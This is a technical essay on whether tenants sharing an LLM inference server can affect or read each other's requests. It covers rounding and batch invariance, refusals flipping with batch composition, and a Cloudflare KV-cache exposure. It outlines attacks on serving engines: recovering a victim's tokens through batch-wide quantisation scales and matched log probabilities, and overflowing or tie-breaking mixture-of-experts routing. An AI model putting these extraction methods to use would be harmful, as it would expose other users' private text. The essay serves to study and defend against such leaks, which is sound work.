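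Total variation distance measures how often the views differ, but not how much a differing view reveals. A distance of 0.01 could mean that the clerk's activity makes late answers one percentage point more common. It could also mean that the service works perfectly 99 times in 100 and otherwise prints the clerk's whole letter on the programmer's screen.

Sun and Xiao prove that such a limit also caps an observer's chance of guessing the text, if the provider reads content only to look it up in the cache. Suppose the clerk's text is one of 1,000 equally likely versions of the same length that differ in only one passage. If the observer's advantage in telling whether a given passage is in the cache is at most 0.01, the chance of guessing the right version is at most 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02, or about 2.1%. That is still low, but higher than the 0.1% chance of a blind guess being right.

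Another kind of guarantee limits the rate of leakage in bits per second. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels – Here to Stay?*, take the formula from information theory. Let X be the signal the clerk's side sends and Y what the programmer observes. H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after observing Y, and T is the average time per signal. The capacity of the channel is

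C = the largest value of (H(X) − H(X | Y)) ÷ T,

where the sender chooses how often to use each signal so as to make C as large as possible. Capacity is an upper limit on how fast a message can get through reliably. A limit of one bit per second permits the loss of a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes.

Capacity is a long-run average, so even a capacity of zero doesn't rule out a leak. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one tick, the second two, the third four, doubling each time. After n bits the average rate is n ÷ (2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as n grows. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 error-free bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion", which specifies what length of message may get through, in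 what time and with what accuracy.

Differential privacy comes from research on publishing statistics about people. Its definition compares a random procedure M on two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record:

Pr[M(S) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) is in E] + δ, for every set of outputs E.

To apply this to a server, let S and S′ be two possible sets of requests from the clerk, and let M produce the programmer's view. The number ε limits how much the clerk's requests can raise the probability of any view. When δ = 0, an ε of 0.1 allows an increase of about 10%, an ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, and an ε of 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000. The number δ allows exceptions to this limit, and a small δ, like a small total variation distance, can still allow a rare disaster. If ε is zero, the inequality limits the total variation distance to δ. If both are zero, the two distributions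 are identical, and Wutschitz and colleagues note that differential privacy is then equivalent to noninterference, provided that users have access to the data they contribute.

A guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0 allows an observer to say "yes" 73% of the time when the clerk is active and 27% of the time otherwise, an advantage of 0.46. Wutschitz and colleagues remark that only values of ε up to 1 offer much protection in theory, although values as high as 10 have stopped specific attacks in practice. The guarantee gets weaker when it must cover several related records, and Tiwari and colleagues point out that ε grows in proportion to the size of the group. A clerk who sends 50 letters about the same patient would have a much weaker guarantee than one who sends a single letter.

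Finally, a provider may run an experiment and find no significant difference. Suppose it measures n response times with the clerk active and n without. At the usual settings, which accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect, the smallest difference in averages that the experiment will reliably detect is about

2.8 × s × √(2 ÷ n),

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much single response times vary. With 100 measurements in each condition, this comes to 0.4 standard deviations. If the clerk's activity shifts response times by a quarter of that, the experiment will find a significant difference only about one time in nine. A negative result therefore permits any effect too small for the experiment to see. Unlike the other forms of statistical isolation, it also says nothing about traffic that nobody tried.

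### How small effects add up

Suppose the programmer's response times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. When the clerk is active, the whole curve shifts toward longer times by 1 millisecond, or a tenth of a standard deviation. On a graph, the two curves would be hard to tell apart.

The best rule for a single observation is to say "clerk active" if the time is above the midpoint between the two averages. Let μ be the distance between the averages in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. The programmer says "yes" with probability Φ(μ/2) if the clerk is active and 1 − Φ(μ/2) if not, which gives

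advantage = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

For μ = 0.1 the two probabilities are 52% and 48%, so the advantage is 0.04.

If the programmer averages 1,000 independent observations, the gap between the curves stays at 1 millisecond, but the random variation shrinks by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. The standard deviation of the averages is then 0.32 milliseconds, so the gap is 3.2 standard deviations wide.

| Observations averaged | Gap in standard deviations | "Yes" if clerk active | "Yes" if clerk inactive | Advantage |
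|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 56% | 44% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 69% | 31% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 94% | 6% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 0.999 |

Making the shift smaller only delays detection. If the provider cuts it to a tenth of its size, the programmer needs 100 times as many observations for the same advantage. In principle, enough observations will reveal any shift that isn't exactly zero.

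A modern version of differential privacy is based on the same arithmetic. Dong and colleagues define a guarantee under which telling whether a person's record is in the data must be at least as hard as telling which of two normal distributions a single draw came from, when their means are μ standard deviations apart. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) gives the rule for combining two guarantees, μ₁ and μ₂, into one of √(μ₁² + μ₂²). *Enhancing Differentially Private Mechanisms via Empirical Bayes* (2026) extends the rule to any number of guarantees. A thousand guarantees of 0.1 therefore combine to 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2, the same as in the table. Dong and colleagues also prove that many small leaks of other kinds, when combined, come to behave like this normal-distribution case.

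Statisticians deal with the problem by setting a total budget and releasing nothing more once they have used it up. A company can do that with a series of reports about its customers. It is hard to see how a provider could do the same with a paying tenant, since the provider would have to stop answering the programmer's questions.

How fast a real observer could collect 1,000 useful observations depends on the system. Decode delivers one token per engine step, so a single 1,000-token answer provides 1,000 timings in 20 to 50 seconds. But successive steps often share much of their noise, and averaging doesn't remove shared noise. The clerk would also have to stay active throughout. A clerk who sends one letter and leaves may give the programmer only a few chances to notice, whereas malicious software on the clinic's computer can repeat its signal for as long as necessary.

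### What a study of refusals could detect

A recent experiment shows how a service can look isolated in one test and fail another. Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but when a request is borderline, a slight change in the model's arithmetic can turn a refusal into an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combined four studies to test whether the batch a request runs in can cause such a change. The engine always picked the most probable token, so the differences in its output did not come from random sampling.

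The initial study covered 31,410 scored answers from three small models. The batch changed the automated scorer's label, for example from "refused" to "complied", for 0.51% of answers on safety tests and 0.14% on tests of ordinary ability. A person reviewed 63 of these changes and found only 17 genuine changes in behaviour. The others were mostly rephrased refusals that the scorer had mislabelled. This put the corrected rate at about 0.16%. A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for batches to affect safety more than ability. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and answers changed from compliance to refusal about twice as often as the other way round.

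The composition study came closest to testing whether one tenant's requests affect another's results. Kadadekar ran prompts in batches of eight under five conditions, which differed in the other requests in the batch, producing 14,250 records. The study detected no effect on the overall results, but it could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points.

That threshold is about 30 times the corrected rate of 0.16%, so effects of the size found in the initial study would not have shown up. An overall rate can also stay the same while individual answers change, because a new refusal cancels out a lost one. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had actually run in the same batch for only 22.1% of the cases. If the others ran separately, the effect among requests that did share a batch would have had to be about 21 points to reach 4.7 points overall.

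Few answers changed, but of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards the unsafe answer. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 75% to 97%, and since the study used the same prompts under several conditions, the 31 changes may come from a smaller number of prompts. Kadadekar concludes that the composition of a batch is not a large hazard overall, and that the evidence does not justify routing requests according to what else is in the batch. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they concern the size of the effect rather than whether it exists.

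In the last study, whose design could answer that question, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the initial study, using vLLM on one type of GPU. With the standard kernels, the label changed again for 22 of the 55 prompts, and the text for 25. With batch-invariant kernels, which give each request bit-for-bit the same result whatever else is in the batch, no label or text changed.

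This design compares answers to the same prompt under different conditions and counts even one changed word, so it does not depend on an average or a threshold. It focuses on cases where changes are most likely. It cannot show how common such changes are, because the 55 prompts were far from a random sample and the batches in these runs do not represent real customers' traffic. But other tenants' requests help determine the batch on a shared service, so a few reproducible differences are enough to show that a service using those standard kernels could not guarantee noninterference. The negative result of the composition study does not contradict this.

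The zero changes out of 55 with batch-invariant kernels are weaker evidence than the 22 changes with standard kernels. The zero supports the explanation that the standard kernels caused the changes, since everything else stayed the same. It doesn't prove that batch-invariant kernels remove every difference for other prompts, larger models or other engines.

### The case for tolerating small leaks

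The classic argument for a weaker standard comes from the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for rating secure computers. Its guideline on covert channels says that some slow channels are deeply embedded in the design of any system that handles several levels of secrecy, and that slowing them further often slows the system for legitimate users. The guideline therefore weighs security against performance, with the same limits that the Multics developers worked to. It sets the upper limit at 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it considers channels below the lower limit, 1 bit per second, acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect serious leaks and respond.

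Moskowitz and Kang show how much suppressing a channel with noise can slow a system. In their example, a database keeps copies of a record at higher levels of secrecy, and a low-level user can change the record only if all the users at higher levels agree. A malicious program at a high level can send one bit per attempt by agreeing or refusing. To disguise this, the system can make every user sometimes refuse at random. With 13 other high-level users and a 10% chance of a random refusal by each user, their model gives a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt instead of 1, but an honest update takes about five attempts on average. With a 20% chance, the capacity falls to 0.03 bits and an honest update takes 28 attempts. The capacity stays above zero as long as updates can succeed.

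For published statistics, a weaker standard is unavoidable. Dong and colleagues give the example of a study that publishes the average cholesterol level of its participants. An average that did not depend on the participants at all would be useless, so a standard can only limit how much it reveals about each of them. This argument does not apply to tenants sharing a machine. The programmer doesn't need an answer that depends on the clerk's letter, and any influence the letter has is a by-product of the sharing. Sharing benefits the tenants by lowering their costs, so the case for tolerating leaks between them depends on how much money it saves.

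Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, rejected the idea that slow leaks are acceptable. They argued that security officers worry about whether secrets get out, not only how quickly, and the answer to one yes-or-no question may be the whole secret. For example, a stranger might care about a patient's letter only because it reveals whether a test was positive. At half a bit per second, a rate acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book, that answer would leak in two seconds.

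Noise does not solve this problem either, because it leaves compromise, in Proctor and Neumann's words, "postponed but not prevented". They imagine a channel that carries one signal every thousand seconds and gets a quarter of the signals wrong. If a spy sends the same yes-or-no answer repeatedly, the receiver can take the majority and be 99% sure of the answer after about five hours. Even a channel so noisy that it carries only a millionth of a bit per second would leak such an answer in less than twelve days.

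They accept that a slow leak may not matter if the information will no longer be secret by the time it gets out, as with some military orders. A leak may also be tolerable if one can put a price on the data and an attack would cost more than it gained. The first exception would not help the clerk, because a medical diagnosis stays sensitive for decades. The second might apply to much of what people send to AI services, but the provider usually can't tell which requests qualify.

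Proctor and Neumann also disputed that covert channels were inevitable. They blamed most of them on moving resources between users according to demand, and recommended fixed or delayed allocation instead. Because they saw no practical way to make a general-purpose processor safe for several levels of secrecy at once, they wanted each level to have its own processors, with only disks and network equipment shared between levels. For an AI service, separate processors would mean at least one GPU per tenant, so tenants could no longer share the batches that make decode affordable.

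## Can one user's request change the numbers in another's answer?

Tenants can share batches under the standard only if no request in a batch changes another's answer in any way. A language model's formulas meet this condition because they compute a text's next token from only that text and the weights. But the GPU programs that carry out these formulas differ from them in small ways, and three of these differences can let the clerk's letter change the numbers behind the programmer's answer. Computers round when they add, some number formats set their scale from the whole batch, and some models send tokens to components that can each accept only a limited number.

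### Rounding depends on the size of the batch

GPUs often run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, this format has only the even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. As a result,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Kernels usually keep running totals in a more precise 32-bit format and round to 16 bits at the end, which makes such differences smaller but doesn't remove them. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals when a program added them in random orders.

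The order depends on the batch because a GPU works fastest when all its processors are busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a row of four numbers and two processors. Suppose the programmer's request needs the sum of 256, 1, 1 and 1. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the row to keep both processors busy. One adds 256 + 1 and gets 256, the other adds 1 + 1 and gets 2, and the combined result is 258. If three other requests are in the batch, each processor has enough work to take whole rows, so one processor adds the programmer's four numbers from left to right and gets 256.

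A model's answers can vary from one run to the next because the load on the server changes, and with it the size of the batch. Many engineers instead blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish, but the kernels that produce the answers usually contain no step whose result depends on that order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched to the last bit.

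### From a rounding difference to a different word

At temperature zero, which turns off random sampling, the engine always picks the token with the highest score. In bfloat16, scores between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125, so a slight change in rounding can put a different token first when the top scores are close. The refusals that changed in Kadadekar's reruns were borderline cases of this kind.

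Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

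Once two answers differ in one token, they rarely match again, because the model bases each new token on the ones it has already produced. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most diverged almost immediately.

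Server load often changes the wording of an answer, but much less often its conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through the SGLang engine eight at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With Qwen3-30B, the wording changed with the load for 790 problems and the final answer changed for 33. With Llama 3.1 70B, the wording changed for 484 and the final answer for 16. Neither model's share of correct answers changed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

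Some services return log probabilities to the programmer along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to particular tokens, and they can change while every word stays the same. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found that changing only the shape of the batch could shift a text classifier's predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points in bfloat16. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same change altered no labels. Switching to 32 bits is not a complete fix, because the scores can still change slightly when the label does not. It also doubles the memory the numbers take up.

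### What the programmer can learn from rounding

The rounding depends on the shape of the batch, not on what the other texts contain. Gond and colleagues explain that a token's result varies because the kernel adds up that token's own numbers in a different order. The neighbours' numbers never enter the sum. Thinking Machines Lab therefore denies that the effect leaks information across the batch, and indeed no passage of the clerk's letter can reach the programmer this way.

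However, noninterference also forbids leaking facts about the load. A tenant who repeatedly sent the same prompt and recorded the log probabilities could tell some batch sizes apart, and so learn something about how busy the machine was. Malicious software at the clinic could use the same effect as a covert channel by sending or withholding a burst of requests large enough to change the order in which the kernels add numbers.

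### Determinism is not enough

A server can be deterministic and still let one user's requests affect another's answers, though engineers often describe the problem as a lack of determinism. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the calculation always produces the same results when given exactly the same requests at the same moments. But each user controls only a few of those requests. The disk with one shared place was also deterministic, and the clerk's commands still changed what the programmer saw.

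Conversely, a service that draws fresh random numbers for each request is not deterministic but can still satisfy Gray's condition.

The property that the arithmetic needs is batch invariance, which *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines for a single kernel K. Let B and B′ be two batches that both contain the request x, at position i in B and position j in B′. The kernel is batch-invariant if, for every such x, B and B′,

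K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ, bit for bit.

The two batches may differ in size, in the other requests they contain, and in the position of x. Zhao and colleagues distinguish batch invariance from position invariance, which requires the same result only when x changes position in a batch of the same shape. Most standard kernels, including those for matrix multiplication, are position-invariant but not batch-invariant.

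### Fixing the order of addition

An engineer makes a kernel batch-invariant by fixing the order in which it adds up each request's numbers. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three kinds of operation in a language model that involve long sums. In normalisation, which rescales the numbers that represent each token, one processor always handles a token's whole row, even when a small batch leaves other processors idle. In matrix multiplication, the work is divided the same way for every batch size. This version was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

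Attention is harder, because a long text needs several processors even when it is alone in the batch. The usual kernels cut the text into a number of pieces that depends on how many processors are free. With four pieces, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes four groups of 250. Thinking Machines Lab solves this by fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the same text always becomes three groups of 256 and one of 232.

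The scheduler can also affect these groups, because it may split the clerk's letter between two steps when the server is busy. Some attention kernels add up the keys and values already in the cache separately from the new ones, so where the engine splits the letter affects the rounding. The clerk's summary then depends on how many other people are using the service. Reusing text from the KV cache can have the same effect. The fix is to write the new keys and values into the cache first, then add up all of them in the same fixed groups.

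Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, one user's request can still change another's answer if the engine chooses between kernels according to the batch. Xin and colleagues found several such choices. For example, the routine that adds up partial results from several GPUs switches algorithms depending on how many bytes the batch sends. Engineers cannot tell from the source code which choices change the numbers. On one small model, two settings of an attention kernel produced different values for 31 of 32 log probabilities, while 18 settings for the expert layers of another model produced results bit-for-bit identical to those from the setting SGLang uses in its deterministic mode.

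The Detent system treats the choice of kernels as a program, traces every path by which the batch could influence that choice, and replaces a few values on those paths with constants. Six constants were enough for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for Qwen3-30B. This makes the choice independent of the batch by construction, but engineers must still supply kernels that are themselves batch-invariant.

Xin and colleagues then tested the complete engines. In up to 26 tests per model, they changed the other requests, the position of the target request or the amount of its text in the cache, and compared the first 16 log probabilities bit for bit. Detent passed every test, as did the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. With standard settings, SGLang failed nine tests on Llama and five on Qwen, while vLLM failed 19 on Llama and two on Qwen.

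### Support and cost

Both engines leave their invariant modes off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta. It runs on fairly recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on models from more than a dozen families, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They list one exception, which all the tested models avoid. If the data that several GPUs combine doesn't come in multiples of 16 bytes, the batch size can still determine which algorithm adds it up. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option. The reasons the two pages give include debugging, reproducible tests and reinforcement learning, but not isolation between customers.

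The first versions were slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, while the first invariant version took 55 seconds and a version with better attention took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's mode at its launch that same month, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version.

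In tests from 2026, Xin and colleagues found larger slowdowns in the engines' own modes, which took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per output token on servers with four GPUs. The largest slowdowns came from runs where requests arrived faster than the slower mode could handle them, so the queue kept growing. In two comparisons at loads that each system could sustain, the engines' modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Detent took 4 to 17% longer than the standard settings after its developers had tuned it for each pattern of traffic. With constants chosen for the wrong kind of traffic, it took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right ones.

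Another approach keeps the fast standard kernels and controls the batches they receive. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone. During decoding, it fills empty places with dummy requests so that every batch has the same shape. Position-invariant kernels then give each request the same result regardless of the other requests in the batch. For a batch of 32 requests, a decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. The dummy requests resemble the unneeded disk reads that Lampson suggested for hiding a program's load.

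*BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. With batches of four requests, this took 5.4 to 6.9% longer than standard vLLM, while vLLM's invariant mode more than doubled the time. All four places held real requests, so the figures don't include what a provider would lose to empty places in quiet periods.

LLM-42 applies the repair only to requests that need it. It produces tokens with the ordinary kernels, recomputes them later in batches of fixed shape, and discards any that do not match. Gond and colleagues wanted to avoid slowing every customer's requests to meet one customer's requirement. In their test of SGLang, a batch of 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of them required deterministic output. For noninterference, though, every tenant needs the protection. LLM-42 also holds tokens back until it has checked them, and whether a token passes can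 depend on the batch that first produced it. Other tenants can therefore affect the timing of the output even if they do not affect the final text.

The company DeepSeek designed its 2026 models for batch invariance. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one attention kernel handles each text on a single processor, and a second spreads a text over several when too few texts remain to fill the GPU. Both add up the numbers in the same order, so the engine can switch between them without changing any bit of the result. DeepSeek describes the overhead in decode as negligible and says its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases, but it gives no timings for either.

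These low figures all come from the systems' own developers. But they cover several quite different designs, which suggests that most of the slowdown in the engines' current modes comes from conservative kernels and not from batch invariance itself.

### When the whole batch sets the scale

Many services save memory and time by storing the numbers that pass through a model in eight bits instead of 16, which is called quantisation. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 values, so the engine needs a scale that spreads them over the range it has to cover. In dynamic quantisation, it calculates the scale from the data as they come in. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, give the formulas for eight-bit integers:

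step = (max − min) ÷ 255

zero point = −round(min ÷ step)

stored integer = round(x ÷ step + zero point), limited to the range 0 to 255

The engine recovers an approximate value for x by subtracting the zero point from the stored integer and multiplying the result by the step. If each token has its own maximum and minimum, no information passes between requests. Per-tensor quantisation instead takes the maximum and minimum from the whole batch.

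Suppose one of the numbers in the programmer's request is 0.30, and every number in the batch lies between −1 and 1. Then the clerk's letter joins the batch, and one of the letter's numbers is 9.

| | Batch from −1 to 1 | Batch from −1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.00784 | 0.0392 |
| Zero point | 128 | 26 |
| Integer stored for 0.30 | 166 | 34 |
| Value recovered | 0.298 | 0.314 |

The programmer's number has changed by about 5% although the programmer's text is the same. How much it changes depends on the content of the clerk's text, which is not the case when only the order of addition changes. A model repeats this process in many layers.

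Foerster and colleagues used this effect to recover text. In their experiments, the attacker and the victim were the only two tenants in the batch. Each decode step processes one token from each of them, and the attacker sees the log probability of the top token in its own answer. The attacker also has a copy of the model. For each step, it reruns its own token alongside candidates for the victim's token, one at a time, starting with those to which the model assigns the highest probability given the text recovered so far. It accepts the first candidate that reproduces the observed log probability to within a millionth, then moves on to the next token. In a real service, the attacker would recover the summary the clerk receives but not the letter, because the letter's tokens go through prefill many at a time.

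The attack recovered 99.6 to 100% of the tokens in runs that finished within the four-hour limit. With a very small model trained on children's stories, it finished all 100 runs on similar stories, but only 12 on Wikipedia articles and eight on news, because the model predicted the next word poorly in those texts. With two general models, it finished 96 and 88 of 100 runs on Wikipedia text. It needed about 1,000 to 1,300 candidates per token with these models, compared with about 25,000 for a search in random order. The secret texts had at most 20 tokens, and the largest model had 135 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have.

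The same method could identify which image of a handwritten digit a victim had sent, if the attacker had that image in its collection. It succeeded in every trial on two deeper image models. Without the exact image, the attacker guessed the digit correctly only 10 to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

A commercial batch with hundreds of tenants would be harder to attack than a batch of two. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the attacker could fill all the other places with copies of one request, which recreates the simple case. Without this step, the attacker can learn only a limited amount at each layer, because only the largest and smallest numbers in the batch affect the scale. If other tenants' numbers already cover a wider range than the clerk's, the attacker learns nothing about the clerk's token from that layer.

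Whether a service is exposed depends on its settings. Foerster and colleagues surveyed the software in April 2026 and found that vLLM's option for converting a model to the eight-bit format FP8 as it runs used a batch-wide scale by default. So did the dynamic quantisation tools in two general-purpose frameworks, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. SGLang offered a batch-wide scale as an option. For eight-bit integers, the main language-model engines already used a separate scale for each token.

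Using a separate scale for each token eliminates the leak. It also tends to be more accurate, because one token's extreme value no longer coarsens the steps for all the others, and it can be faster, because the GPU doesn't have to search the whole batch for a maximum. Unlike fixing the order of addition, this repair therefore has little or no drawback. Fixed scales that the provider calculates in advance also work.

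Noise would hamper an attack on a real service. Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt 20 times at temperature zero through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to various providers, and used the same provider each time. The log probabilities varied far too much for an attack that relies on matches to within a millionth. Possible causes include differences in hardware and software, and changes in how providers select tokens. Changes in the order of addition also create noise. A provider that introduced batch-invariant kernels but kept a batch-wide scale might therefore make the attack easier, because the remaining differences would come more directly from other people's data.

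### Experts with limited room

Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts. In parts of such a model, a component called the router sends each token through only a few of many separate blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

Popular experts can become a bottleneck. Limiting how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch can prevent this, but it makes requests compete for places. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens and takes those with the highest router scores. The programmer's token scores 0.7 and is accepted when no other token in the batch scores higher. If the clerk's letter contributes two tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the programmer's token goes to another expert or to no expert at all. Its numbers then come from different weights, which can change them far more than rounding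 does.

Foerster and colleagues summarise attacks that researchers demonstrated on such designs in 2024. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed that an attacker could fill up experts to degrade or manipulate the answers of others in the same batch, which breaks the integrity side of noninterference. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona and colleagues recovered a victim's prompt from a model in which experts choose their tokens. They exploited the rule for breaking ties between tokens with equal scores. A correct guess at the victim's text produces a tie, and the attacker can see its effect in their own output.

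It is unclear how many current models still make requests compete for experts. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the router selects experts by a score for each token, except in the first few layers, where it uses a fixed rule that depends only on which token it is. Neither method depends on other requests, but requests could still compete afterwards if the experts' capacity is limited.

Tests of batch invariance provide indirect evidence. vLLM's developers report that several mixture-of-experts models pass, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS. Xin and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B's results stayed bitwise identical when up to 32 other requests joined the batch. If these models turned tokens away from full experts, such tests should fail whenever the batches are large enough to fill an expert. Requests therefore probably do not compete for space in these models' experts, at least with these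 engines. Companies that keep their models private could use either design.

The provider can fix this by sending every token to the experts its own scores select, regardless of how many other tokens go to the same ones. The provider then has to reserve enough memory for an uneven batch, and a step may take longer when many tokens need the same expert.

### What remains after the three repairs

Random sampling can still let one request affect another. An engine that draws random numbers for the whole batch in sequence may give the programmer a different number when the clerk's request is present. Gray's condition allows this if the numbers are truly unpredictable. But SGLang's deterministic mode uses a fixed seed unless the user chooses another, so the request alone should determine the answer. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers stayed the same when every request in the batch sampled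 in the ordinary way, but changed in all 20 tests in which one neighbour used a different sampling method, such as always taking the most probable token. A neighbour's choice of setting could thus alter the programmer's answer even though the kernels were invariant. CoRun attaches the state of the random number generator to each request to prevent this, and Detent accepts only seeded sampling when it has to reproduce random answers.

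The guarantees also apply only within one installation. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share a model, and Detent has similar limits. A large provider may run the same model on several kinds of GPU and send requests to whichever has room. If the clerk's requests fill one group of GPUs, the programmer's question may go to another group that rounds differently. The influence then comes through the program that distributes requests, so fixing the engine cannot remove it.

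Tuning creates a similar path for influence over longer periods. Detent's constants stay fixed while it serves requests, but a provider would want to update them when traffic changes. In the mathematics test, constants chosen for a light load could produce different wording from those chosen for a heavy one. If the provider adjusts the constants to suit its customers' traffic, their combined behaviour affects everyone's answers again. Updating on a fixed schedule doesn't prevent this if the new values still depend on recent traffic.

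Error messages are also part of a tenant's view. Detent checks that its fixed choices are valid for each new combination of inputs, and stops the engine with an error if they are not. This is safer than silently using another kernel, but when there are very many possible combinations, Detent's developers can test only a sample in advance. One tenant's unusual request could therefore in principle stop the engine and interrupt the answers of everyone on the server.

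## How does one user's data end up in another's answer?

Rounding can change the programmer's answer without putting any of the clerk's letter into it. A mistake in how the engine handles memory is more serious because it can put text from the letter into the answer. Engineers reported several such mistakes in vLLM and SGLang in 2026, and one exposed real customers' text.

### Why old data stays in GPU memory

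An operating system normally clears memory before passing it from one program to another. This does not protect tenants from each other, because the serving engine is a single program that handles everyone's requests and reuses its KV cache blocks without clearing them.

This is safe as long as each request reads only its own entries. The programmer's 40-token question takes three blocks of 16 tokens, and the eight unused places may still hold keys and values from the letter. The engine keeps a count of each request's tokens and a list of its blocks. With the correct count, attention stops after the 40th token. If the count were 48, the model would treat the leftovers as part of the question. If the list contained a wrong block number, the model could read the keys and values of 16 tokens from anywhere in the pool. The model uses these keys and values exactly as it uses those of the prompt,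 so it can repeat or summarise the text they represent.

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that engines leave the cache uncleared to save time. The time saved should be small. With Llama 2 13B, the letter's 188 blocks hold about 2.5 gigabytes. A GPU that can write 20 terabytes per second would clear them in an eighth of a millisecond, while an engine step takes 20 milliseconds or more. Clearing the working space would probably take longer, because the model fills many temporary buffers in every layer at every step, and the engine would have to write each of them twice.

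### The Cloudflare exposure

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells access to AI models through its Workers AI service. On 27 August 2026, it launched Z.ai's programming model GLM-5.3 on the service. Until 9 September, customers who sent this model very long prompts could get back text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. The bug affected 155 responses, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens.

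Cloudflare offered the model with a context window, the longest text it accepts, of 1,048,576 tokens. But Cloudflare ran prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, and the cache on the prefill GPUs had room for only 681,280 tokens. Memory is scarce with models of this size, and Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the company compresses both the weights and the KV cache to make them fit.

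A prompt of 700,000 tokens was therefore within the advertised limit but too long for the prefill machines. Cornelißen and Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) explain what happened to such a prompt:

1. The decode machine reserved enough pages, or blocks of cache, for the whole prompt.
2. On the prefill side, SGLang marked the request as rejected and replaced the prompt with a placeholder of one token.
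3. A later check tested whether the request had finished, but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request continued.
4. The prefill machine sent the cache for the placeholder, which filled a single page.
5. The decode machine read all the reserved pages. The others still held keys and values from earlier requests.

The customer received a fluent answer that drew on strangers' text, along with the ordinary status code for success.

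Cloudflare had known about the mismatch before the launch but assumed that SGLang would reject overlong prompts with an error. Its tests checked status codes, speed and output streaming, which all looked normal, but not whether the answers were correct. Even a statistical test comparing answers to ordinary prompts could have run for months without finding a difference, because prompts of up to 681,280 tokens did not trigger the bug.

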